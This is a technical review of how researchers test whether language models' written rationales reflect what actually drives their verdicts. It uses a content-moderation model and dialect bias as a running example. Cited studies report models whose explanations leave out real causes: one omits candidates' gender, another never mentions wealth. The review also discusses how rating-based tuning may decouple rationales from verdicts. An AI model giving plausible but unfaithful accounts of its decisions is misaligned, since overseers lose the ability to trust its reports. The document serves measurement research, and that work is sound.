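To check whether T5 was a reasonable stand-in for a person, three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their judgments of whether a rationale helped agreed much less (0.29). Of the 159 rationales that helped T5, only 50 helped the researchers. Most of the others made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the verdict from the input.

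### What raters preferred

A developer who trains on quality ratings most needs to know whether raters prefer the rationales that help a simulator. Hase and colleagues collected ratings for 200 examples from each dataset. For each example, crowdworkers saw five explanations in random order, one from each design and one from a person, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each explained the choice of answer. The researchers told the workers to judge support for the answer rather than literal truth, and to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the question or the answer. They then removed workers who had rated obviously bad explanations highly, which left 902 of 1,200 responses.

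The average ratings, grouped by what the rationale did to the simulator's prediction, were:

| Rationales | Made it wrong | No difference | Made it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| CommonsenseQA, non-leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| SNLI, non-leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In every row, people gave the highest average rating to rationales that made no difference. Leakage best predicted a high rating. In a regression on the simulator's three predictions, success from the rationale alone was associated with a rating 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI. Success from the input and rationale together was associated with smaller increases, 0.14 on CommonsenseQA and 0.20 on SNLI, and of these two only the SNLI increase was statistically significant.

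These effects are modest on a five-point scale, and their ranking depends on the regression. In the raw averages, leaking rationales scored only 0.14 and 0.19 points higher than non-leaking ones, while the gaps for successful prediction from both texts were larger, at 0.26 and 0.37 points.

Still, the result suggests that a reward model trained on such ratings might learn to reward rationales for making the verdict obvious. Suppose a rater compares two rationales for the Eastside post, "The post demeans a group of people" and "The verdict depended on the taunt and on the word 'finna'." The second is more faithful, but it doesn't show which label the model chose, so such a reward would favour the first.

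The study shows that a rise in ratings is poor evidence that rationales have become more informative about the model. It doesn't show that training on these ratings would make rationales less faithful, because Hase and colleagues didn't train on them and LAS doesn't measure faithfulness directly.

### Training rationales to help a simulator

Hase and colleagues also tried to train for informative rationales directly, in what they describe as a game between two models. One model classifies inputs and writes rationales, and the other tries to simulate it. Both learn at the same time. The first model still trains on correct labels and human explanations, but its rationales also earn the reward

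αP(v | x, r) − (1 − α)P(v | r),

where both probabilities come from the simulator. The first term rewards a rationale r that makes the verdict v predictable alongside the input x, and the second penalises one that gives it away. The verdicts themselves earn nothing for being easy to predict.

With α = 0.8, the penalty is weak enough that a rationale scores higher by stating the verdict than by giving a partly informative reason. Simply stating the verdict scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A rationale that leaves the simulator guessing among three options without the input scores more than 0.6 only if it makes the simulator over 83% sure of the verdict once the input is available.

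The first of the researchers' two training methods used an approximation to pass the simulator's error back through the choice of words. For the shared model that wrote for its predicted label, this reduced leakage on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised LAS from −1.31 to 3.08. But of the four changes in LAS across the two shared models and two datasets, only one was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI for the model that wrote without a label. Even that result is doubtful, because when Hase and colleagues retrained the ordinary version of this system from two other random starting points, it scored −5.55 and −4.66, both better than the −10.08 reached with the first method.

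The second method, reinforcement learning, was unstable. On CommonsenseQA, LAS for the model that wrote rationales for its predicted label fell to −9.15, and the simulator's accuracy fell from 92.31% to 77.47%.

Two models that train together may also start to give words meanings that people don't share. Hase and colleagues trained a new simulator to calculate the final scores, which guards against habits peculiar to the first one. But the new simulator also learned from the model's rationales, so it could pick up any private meanings in them.

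### Where LAS breaks down

When nearly every rationale leaks, LAS gives half the weight to the few that don't. Suppose 990 rationales leak and 10 don't. One changed prediction among the 10 moves that group's gain by 10 points and LAS by 5. If all 1,000 leak, LAS is undefined. Hase and colleagues' SNLI results show the effect of this weighting. The shared model that wrote rationales for its predicted label scored 4.34, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.12 points. On the development data, it scored 2.70, with an interval of ±8.59.

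Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a case in which LAS was higher for the worse explanations. They trained several models to write explanations for a version of e-SNLI that has a picture in place of the first sentence. A model given the picture, the sentence and the label had an LAS of 0.047. A model given only the label scored higher, at 0.068, although its explanations could not draw on the picture or the sentence.

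LAS also depends on the simulator. Sia and colleagues object that the same model and explanations can get different faithfulness scores if the tester changes simulators. In Hase and colleagues' own checks, the same human explanations and labels for SNLI scored 4.31 with T5 as the simulator but −1.09 with RoBERTa-Large.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, studied the simulator's influence more systematically. They tested measures of this general kind, without the adjustment for leakage, by using the verdict itself as the rationale. They argued that a reliable measure should meet three requirements:

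- The bare verdict gets the highest score, because nothing could agree with the verdict better.
- The score stays the same if a tester paraphrases this rationale, and changes if the tester alters its meaning.
- The score of the bare verdict doesn't depend on how accurate the classifier is.

No measure that used a pretrained simulator met all three. With simulators much like Hase and colleagues', stating the verdict improved predictions on e-SNLI by only 9.1 points, and the improvement differed by 33.0 points between the classifier's correct and wrong verdicts. This is probably because a pretrained simulator can already guess most correct verdicts from the input, so a rationale can improve those predictions only a little but can improve predictions of wrong verdicts much more.

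Chan and colleagues then trained simulators from random weights, with no general knowledge of language. Stating the verdict now improved predictions by 54.8 points, and the difference between correct and wrong verdicts shrank to 1.9. In a small study with people, they imitated this lack of knowledge by shifting every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". On CoS-E, however, a simulator without pretraining responded less to changes in meaning than pretrained simulators trained on the correct labels. It is also less like the language model whose behaviour it is supposed to predict.

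Their results call for caution when comparing two checkpoints, because if tuning changes the classifier's accuracy, a simulation score can change even though the rationales are no better or worse. Scoring correct and wrong verdicts separately would help reveal this.

### Removing the leaked information

Later measures try to separate what a rationale gives away from what it adds. *REV* (2022) compares the rationale with a *vacuous* one that merely combines the input and the label in a statement. For the hamburger question, a vacuous rationale would be "People eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun." The measure is

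H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B),

where Y is the label, B the vacuous rationale, R the real one, and H the uncertainty about the label that remains for a trained evaluator model. A rationale scores well if it contains new information that supports the label, such as the fact that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

*RORA* (2024) points out a problem with this subtraction: the vacuous rationale states the label, so it can leave the evaluator with almost no uncertainty for the real rationale to reduce. *RORA* instead finds the parts of a rationale that leak the label and trains the evaluator not to rely on them, so the score depends on what the remaining parts contribute. This also avoids averaging over LAS's two groups, which *RORA* describes as unreliable when leakage is common.

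Neither repair makes the score a test of faithfulness. The sentence "The post uses degrading imagery to strip a religious minority of its dignity" is made up, yet it adds new information in favour of "hateful", and much of that information would remain after obvious giveaways were removed. Chan and colleagues similarly note that the bare verdict gets the top score in their framework but doesn't show how the model decided. They conclude that research on rationales should move beyond measures of agreement with the label.

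The problem applies to any test in which the simulator predicts only the verdict on the original input. Suppose the moderation model's rationales describe every flagged post as "demeaning" and every other post as "banter". A simulator that reads these rationales will predict every verdict correctly, whether the model relies on insults, dialect or the length of the post. To distinguish between these possibilities, the simulator has to predict the model's verdict when the post is changed.

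### Predicting verdicts on other inputs

Sia and colleagues use the explanation to construct a new input and run the classifier on it. If a classifier's verdict is that a scene contradicts a sentence about a dog, and the explanation is "the animal is not a dog but a cat", then replacing "dog" with "cat" in the sentence should change the verdict to "entailment". If the verdict stays at "contradiction", the explanation is probably unfaithful or incomplete. A score based on this test correctly ranked the writer with full information above all the writers with missing inputs. The test needs no trained simulator, but it needs a language model to rewrite the sentence correctly, and its rules apply only to tasks like SNLI.

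In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed a more general test, *counterfactual simulatability*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said that it isn't.

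The test has four steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that it might help to answer.
2. A simulator decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. The simulator may use common sense to fill gaps, but must follow the explanation wherever it applies.
3. The tester discards questions for which the explanation implies no answer.
4. The model answers the remaining questions. *Precision* is the share of its answers that match the simulator's.

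On the Eastside post, the rationale about demeaning language implies that replacing "cry" with "drive" should make the post acceptable, and it does, with the score falling to 0.15. The rationale also implies that replacing "finna" with "about to" should make no difference, but that edit flips the verdict by lowering the score below the threshold. Precision on these two edits is therefore 50%. A tester who didn't think to change the dialect word would have measured 100%.

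Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, on yes/no questions from StrategyQA and on choosing the better of two responses, as a generative judge does. The explanations' precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9% on the questions and from 85.2% to 93.0% on the comparisons, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Explanations given before the answer were no more precise overall than those given after it.

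The measure could detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

They also asked people to rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and explanation order. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Noise in the ratings can't easily explain this, because different raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388.

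Chen and colleagues infer that "naively optimizing human approvals" may not make explanations more precise. This is a reasonable prediction about training, but they did not test it. A correlation of zero also suggests that selecting for plausibility would leave precision about the same rather than lower it. Selection would decouple rationales from verdicts only if the selected rationales matched the model's behaviour less well. This could happen on particular inputs, such as posts in dialect, without showing up in an average. Chen and colleagues propose training on a simulator's score instead of human approval, which is close to what Counterfactual Simulation Training now does.

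The choice of follow-up questions can distort the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises one such question from this line of work. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, but the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills.

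### Results with newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids invented questions by taking its inputs from real datasets. Most describe a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and the model must answer yes or no. The counterfactual is another person from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. Five language models predicted the answers of 18 models, including four of the predictors themselves, first from the original case and answer, then with the explanation as well. The score is the share of errors that the explanation removed:

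(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which removed 9.55 of the 27.5 points of error, or 34.7%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change when it didn't. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor made this mistake 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. The three weaker predictors gained about 11 or 12 points of accuracy, and the two stronger ones gained 5.

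To test whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, they removed 35.9% of errors, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. The difference is evidence of some self-knowledge, but it is small, since the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit in each family. A good score therefore mostly shows that the explanation describes how models of this kind tend to decide.

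The averages also don't show that between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, but the prediction changed when those details changed.

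Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, removing 6.0% of errors on average, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. For one Gemma model, they made predictions of its moral choices substantially worse. On questions about social stereotypes, explanations removed 9.4% of errors for one model and 2.9% for another. Moral dilemmas and stereotype questions are closer to content moderation than medical records are, so a good average may not carry over to dialect bias.

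In the study's OLMo 3 checkpoints, explanations became more predictive across supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, reaching 34.3% for the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. This is some evidence against the idea that preference tuning generally makes explanations less informative. But the preferences concerned whole responses to many kinds of request, not the quality of rationales for a classifier's verdicts.

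Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have removed only 77.8% of the errors. The model's explanations removed 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### Model simulators and human readers

Most of these results come from language models predicting other language models. People may benefit much less from rationales. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people with language models as predictors, using StrategyQA questions changed in seven ways. Language models made some of the changes, and others followed fixed rules, such as replacing a key term with a synonym or changing "all" to "some".

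Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The weaker model may have improved partly because it answered more often. Without explanations, it scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions, which is worse than random guessing and suggests that it often gave no answer.

The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6 points when the new question included extra background facts to a loss of 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the question.

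Hong and Roth read the participants' notes to find out why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model applied to the new question. They did harm when they contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Participants sometimes abandoned a correct prediction after reading such a detail.

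A moderation team that tests its rationales only with a language model could therefore overestimate how much they help its staff. It could also miss the rise in confidence, which is a risk if moderators then check fewer of the model's decisions. The study was small, with 100 human predictions for each type of question under each condition, so the two-point average gain is uncertain. But people and the language model made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, which is too low for one to replace the other.

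## Comparing a model before and after rationale tuning

To show that tuning has decoupled rationales from verdicts, a developer needs to measure how often the rationales cite what drives the verdicts. Comprehensiveness requires rationales made of words highlighted in the input, LAS depends on a simulator, and the noise and attribution tests measure what influences a rationale rather than what it reports. A more direct test is to edit one feature of the input, check whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the rationale cited that feature. The developer also needs an experiment that separates the effect of the rationale reward from other changes during training.

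### Inserting a word that changes the verdict

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for a word or short phrase W that changes the verdict when inserted into an input x. They counted the rationale for the edited input x′ as unfaithful if it contained none of the inserted words:

verdict(x′) ≠ verdict(x) and W ∩ rationale(x′) = ∅.

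In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing with a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral". When the hypothesis said "a blue suit" instead, the model sensibly answered "contradiction", but its rationale was "A man is not a tall person."

To find such insertions, the researchers trained a T5 model to fill gaps in a text so that the text fitted a given label. They then asked it for words that would fit a different label, with four candidates at each of four positions. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They applied the test to the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared using LAS. The table gives the share of test inputs for which the search found a verdict-changing insertion that the rationale left out:

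| Dataset | Range across the four designs |
|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 31–37% |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense?) | 43–52% |
| CoS-E | 49–59% |

No design was consistently the most faithful. One author read 800 instances and found no rationale that paraphrased the inserted words, so simple word matching was good enough for these models.

The percentages depend on how hard the tester searches, because one unmentioned insertion is enough to count against an input. They also depend on the kind of word inserted. For one shared model on e-SNLI, rationales left out 60% of the random words that changed a verdict, but 46% of the verdict-changing words that the trained editor inserted. A developer who ran a new search on each checkpoint could therefore mistake a difference between searches for an effect of tuning.

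Reusing the insertions that worked on the untuned model would also be a mistake, because it would make the tuned model seem less sensitive to the cue than it is. Some of those insertions will have only just changed the untuned model's verdicts, and they would often fail to change the verdicts of any other model, including one trained without a rationale reward. She should choose the insertions before running either checkpoint.

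Atanasova and colleagues' other test builds a new input from the rationale, as Sia and colleagues' test does. It detected unfaithful rationales for 8–10% of e-SNLI inputs and 23–40% of ComVE inputs. But it needs rules written for each task, and the researchers could not write any for CoS-E.

### Comparing influential words with harmless ones

A model can pass the insertion test by copying its whole input into the rationale, so Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, checked whether rationales mention influential insertions more often than harmless ones. They also objected to counting only changed verdicts, because an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the verdict, while a far larger move from 1% to 49% may not.

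They measured the effect by the *total variation distance*,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(v | x′) − P(v | x)|,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts v. Replacing "finna" in the Eastside post lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.62 to 0.41 and raises that of "not hateful" by the same amount, so the TVD is 0.21. Their *correlational counterfactual test*, or CCT, is the correlation between TVD and mention,

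CCT = corr(TVD, M),

where M is 1 if the rationale mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. Copying the whole input no longer helps, because a model that mentions everything gives no sign of which words mattered.

The two tests can disagree sharply. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model, now several generations old, when it gave its verdict first:

| Dataset | Verdict-changing insertions left out | CCT |
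|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions with long explanations) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the insertion test, but its explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, and they mentioned harmless insertions nearly as often as influential ones.

CCT requires the probability of every verdict, which some commercial models don't reveal. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* proposes a simpler version, *phi-CCT*, which replaces TVD with 1 if the verdict flips and 0 if it doesn't. Across many models and prompts, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT. It depends on three quantities: the share h of flips for which the rationale mentions the cue (the *hit rate*), the share s of non-flips for which it does so (the *false-citation rate*), and the number k of flips per non-flip. The formula is

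phi-CCT = √k (h − s) / √[(hk + s)((1 − h)k + 1 − s)].

The dependence on k complicates comparisons between checkpoints. With a hit rate of 40% and a false-citation rate of 5%, phi-CCT is 0.43 if the edit flips 20% of verdicts but only 0.21 if it flips 2%. Tuning that made the verdicts less sensitive to the cue could therefore halve the score, even if the model mentioned the cue at the same rates as before. Flips can be that rare in practice. On ComVE, random insertions changed 1.4% of the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

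Both correlations also depend on word matching, which misses synonyms and would count "the word 'finna' is irrelevant here" as a mention. Single-word edits, like deletions, can miss a feature when another feature alone is enough for the verdict.

### Editing a whole concept

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts instead of words. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and explained its choices by age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, and its explanations never mentioned gender.

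In the full method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question and writes versions in which one concept is missing or different. The researchers sample 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for each concept C:

- **Causal effect:** the average of D(P(v | x′) ‖ P(v | x)) over the edited versions x′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.
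- **Implied effect:** the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that treat C as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. Because 50 samples give only a rough estimate of each effect, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts in other questions.

On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The intervals overlap too much to rank these models, which are all old now. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

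The results for individual concepts are more informative. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mentions of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had the largest effect on its answers (0.64), but GPT-4o never gave wealth as a reason in its explanations. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid such judgments when a question mentions social identity.

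A single score can hide this kind of omission. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored a respectable 0.72 because its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which affected its answers. But they mentioned wealth only 2% of the time, although wealth had nearly as large an effect (0.28, against 0.37 for the tasks). A developer worried about dialect should therefore report the causal and implied effects of dialect itself.

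Concept-level edits suit dialect well, because rewriting the Eastside post as "Those Eastside fans are about to cry all the way home" changes "Them" and "finna" together. But the rewrite might also soften the tone. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated and that GPT-4o sometimes makes editing mistakes.

Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction between self-consistency and faithfulness also applies to these tests. It matters less for decoupling, where the developer wants to know whether the rationales still report features that demonstrably change the verdicts.

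### Four training arms and a control

To isolate the effect of the rationale reward, which Ferreira and colleagues' Math Book and BiasQA experiments could not do, a developer can train several copies of one starting checkpoint:

| Arm | Verdict reward | Rationale reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Verdict only | Yes | No |
| Rationale only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled control | Yes | Same pairs of rationales, with the preferred one chosen at random |

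The "neither" arm trains for as many steps as the others on the model's own unranked outputs, which shows what further training does by itself. The "verdict only" arm is needed because rewarding verdicts can also worsen rationales, as it did for Wang and colleagues' judges. If m is the hit rate or another measure of the match, the effect of the rationale reward is

m(both) − m(verdict only)

when the developer also rewards verdicts, and

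m(rationale only) − m(neither)

when she doesn't.

The shuffled control uses the same posts, rationales and number of steps as the "both" arm, but its preferences contain no information about quality. If its rationales decouple from its verdicts just as much, the raters' taste is not the cause. The two rationales in each pair should support the same verdict. They should also have similar lengths, or the model may simply learn to write longer or shorter rationales.

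Every arm then gets the same test posts, edits and decoding settings. The developer must recheck which verdicts flip for each trained model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) recorded which insertions changed the starting model's verdicts and kept using those records during training. They warn that part of the measured improvement may come from verdicts shifting towards the old records rather than from more faithful explanations.

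Training results also vary from run to run, so each arm needs several runs with different random seeds. Hase and Potts (2026) used five in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

### An example with 1,000 posts

Suppose the developer collects 1,000 posts that each contain a dialect word. She replaces the word with its Standard English equivalent, records whether the moderation model's verdict flips, and checks whether the rationale for the *original* post cites dialect. She does this for the starting checkpoint and for the model trained with both rewards:

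| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips | 200 | 210 |
| Flips where the rationale cites dialect | 80 (40%) | 42 (20%) |
| Verdict doesn't flip | 800 | 790 |
| Non-flips where the rationale cites dialect | 40 (5%) | 16 (2%) |

The hit rate falls by 20 percentage points. If the two sets of flips were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 210) ≈ 0.044,

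or 4.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.7 points, and so an approximate 95% interval of 11 to 29 points for the fall.

The size of the drop depends on which posts are counted. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score in which an example fails only if the verdict flips and the explanation leaves out the change. Over all 1,000 posts, this score would fall only from 88% to 83%, because the verdict doesn't flip on most posts and those posts can't fail. The paper therefore also reports how often the explanation mentions the change when the verdict does flip.

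The hit rate has the opposite weakness, since a model could raise it to 100% by citing dialect in every rationale. Hase and Potts use a balanced score, the geometric mean of the hit rate and the *correct-silence rate*, which here is the share of non-flips where the rationale doesn't cite dialect:

- Before tuning: √(0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.62
- After tuning: √(0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 0.44

The balanced score is 0 for a model that always cites dialect and for one that never does. It doesn't depend directly on how many verdicts flip, unlike phi-CCT, which falls from 0.43 to 0.31 in this example.

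After tuning, a moderator who sees dialect cited in a rationale has slightly more reason to believe it, because 42 of 58 such citations accompanied a flip (72%), compared with 80 of 120 before tuning (67%). But rationales that don't mention dialect became less trustworthy. The share of them that accompanied a flip rose from 14% (120 of 880) to 18% (168 of 942).

Also, some of the citations counted as false may be true. If replacing the dialect word lowers a post's hate score from 0.90 to 0.60, the verdict stays the same, but dialect still contributed to the score. If the model provides probabilities, the developer should also calculate CCT.

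### Why a paired bootstrap is better

The approximate interval treats the 200 flips before tuning and the 210 afterwards as if they came from different posts. Most of them probably come from the same posts, and a rationale that cited dialect before tuning is more likely than others to cite it afterwards. A *paired bootstrap* takes this into account:

1. Draw 1,000 posts at random from the test set with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
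2. For each post drawn, keep its results from both checkpoints together.
3. Recalculate both hit rates and the difference between them.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose 170 posts flip at both checkpoints, and the rationales cite dialect on 68 of them before tuning, on 34 afterwards, and on 30 both times. The interval for the fall in the hit rate then narrows to about 13 to 27 points. The fall also doesn't come from a change in which posts flip, since the hit rate on these same 170 posts drops from 40% to 20%.

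The same procedure gives an interval for the balanced score or phi-CCT, which have no equally simple formula. If the developer makes several edits to each post, she should resample whole posts, because edits to one post tend to give similar results. Hase and Potts resample both test examples and training seeds, so their intervals also reflect differences between runs.

The other arms show how much of the fall to attribute to the rationale reward. Suppose their hit rates are:

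| Model | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40% |
| Neither reward | 39% |
| Verdict reward only | 36% |
| Rationale reward only | 27% |
| Shuffled control | 35% |
| Both rewards | 20% |

Adding the rationale reward to the verdict reward lowers the hit rate by 16 points, from 36% to 20%. The shuffled control is only 1 point below the "verdict only" arm, so nearly all of the 16-point drop comes from what raters preferred. Without the verdict reward, the rationale reward lowers the hit rate by 12 points instead of 16, but the 4-point difference is too small to interpret with this many flips.

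### Verdicts that flip by chance

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a clinical AI agent's decisions change when its input doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, they ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. Two runs on the same case disagreed about a yes/no action 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Always choosing the most probable token removed the disagreement for three of four models the researchers ran themselves, but not for a model hosted by an outside provider.

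They also derive how chance and a real effect combine:

expected flip rate = average chance rate + δ²,

where δ is the change that the edit makes to the probability of a verdict. Suppose the moderation model called the Eastside post hateful with probability 0.62 instead of applying a fixed threshold. Two runs on the original post would disagree 47% of the time, and two runs on the version with "about to" 48%. One run on each version would disagree 52% of the time. The dialect word changes the probability by 21 points but adds only about 4 points to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the chance rate doesn't show that a cue is harmless.

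The developer should therefore classify every version of every post several times and compare the average verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a majority vote over five runs removed only 39% of the chance disagreement, so a few repeats may not be enough.

Chance flips also affect the hit rate, because we shouldn't expect a rationale to cite dialect when dialect didn't cause the flip. Suppose rerunning the unedited posts flips 50 verdicts at each checkpoint. As a rough correction, she can assume that 50 of the flips in the main test were also due to chance, and that their rationales cite dialect as rarely as those for non-flips. The corrected hit rates are about 52% before tuning and 26% afterwards, so chance flips don't explain the fall. But if tuning had made the verdicts less stable, with 110 chance flips afterwards, the corrected rate after tuning would be about 40%, and unstable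 verdicts would account for more than half of the apparent loss.

Other edits help show what the model is reacting to. Bellibatlu and colleagues' set-up includes versions with an irrelevant attribute and versions with a rare word. For the Eastside post, changing "all the way home" to "the whole way home" would show how easily a small edit flips the verdict. Replacing "finna" with an uncommon Standard English phrase such as "poised to" would help show whether the model is reacting to dialect or only to unusual words.

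### Shorter rationales

A shorter rationale has less room to mention any cue. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* asked models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the length of the explanations affected how often they mentioned both influential and harmless words. Cheah and colleagues found that their training shortened explanations, especially those that didn't mention the inserted word.

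In the 1,000-post example, the false-citation rate also fell, from 5% to 2%. The tuned model may therefore have become less likely to mention dialect in general, without becoming much worse at identifying when it matters. To test this, the developer can ask for longer rationales until the false-citation rate returns to 5%. If the hit rate also returns to 40%, the loss came from brevity. If it reaches only 25%, the rationales have become worse at separating posts where dialect matters from those where it doesn't.

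*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* turns this idea into a score. It plots the hit rate against the false-citation rate for each requested length and measures the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. A short rationale that doesn't mention dialect still leaves the author uninformed, but asking for longer rationales is much easier than retraining the model.

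### Checking the mention detector

A developer with thousands of rationales will probably use a program or another language model to detect mentions of the cue, and her results will depend on the detector she chooses. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A keyword search classified 74.4% of them as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of language models for the remaining cases raised the figure to 82.6%, while the figure was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

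The detectors disagreed most about hints that gave someone's opinion. For those hints, the keyword search with the panel counted 97.3% of responses as acknowledging the hint, and Claude counted 53.9%. Young attributes the gap to different standards. A keyword search checks only whether the response mentions the hint, while Claude was supposed to judge whether the response treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The choice of detector also changed how the models ranked, with one Qwen model dropping from first to seventh out of 12.

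Using the same detector for both checkpoints doesn't solve the problem if tuning changes the wording. The original rationales might quote "finna", while the tuned ones refer to "the informal phrasing", which a keyword search would miss. Suppose the detector has no false positives but finds 90% of real citations before tuning and only 60% afterwards. The true numbers are then about 89 citations among 200 flips before tuning and 70 among 210 after, or 44% and 33%, so the true fall is 11 points rather than the measured 20.

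People should therefore read a random sample of rationales from each checkpoint, including ones where the detector found nothing. They should not know which checkpoint wrote a rationale or whether the verdict flipped. They should record separately whether each rationale mentions dialect and whether it presents dialect as a factor in the verdict. The detector should also be run on posts with no dialect words, where any citation it reports is false. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly validated its keyword patterns on responses to prompts without a hint.

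### Reading the result

Even after these checks, the developer needs to know whether the rationales or the verdicts changed. If the model gives its verdict first, she can supply the starting model's verdicts and have the tuned model write only the rationales, as Admoni and colleagues did. Any remaining fall must come from the rationales. Hase and Potts use a simulator that predicts the model's answer to the edited question without being given its reasoning. If this simulator does as well after training as before, but one given the reasoning does better or worse, the change is probably in the reasoning.

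The same fall in the detected hit rate, from 40% to 20%, can arise in four ways:

| Pattern | Verdicts that flip | Detected citations among them | Further evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale moved | 200 → 200 | 80 → 40 | Human readers confirm that the citations are gone | Decoupling: the verdicts depend on dialect as before, but the rationales report it less often |
| Verdict moved | 200 → 400 | 80 → 80 | Rationales for the same posts are much the same | Decoupling: more verdicts depend on dialect, and the rationales don't reflect this |
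| Both moved | 200 → 300 | 80 → 60 | More posts flip, and posts that flipped before tuning have lost citations | Decoupling from both sides, so changing only the rationale reward may not be enough |
| Only wording changed | 200 → 200 | 80 → 40 | Human readers find 80 citations at both checkpoints | No decoupling: the detector misses the new wording |

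## Training rationales against the model's own behaviour

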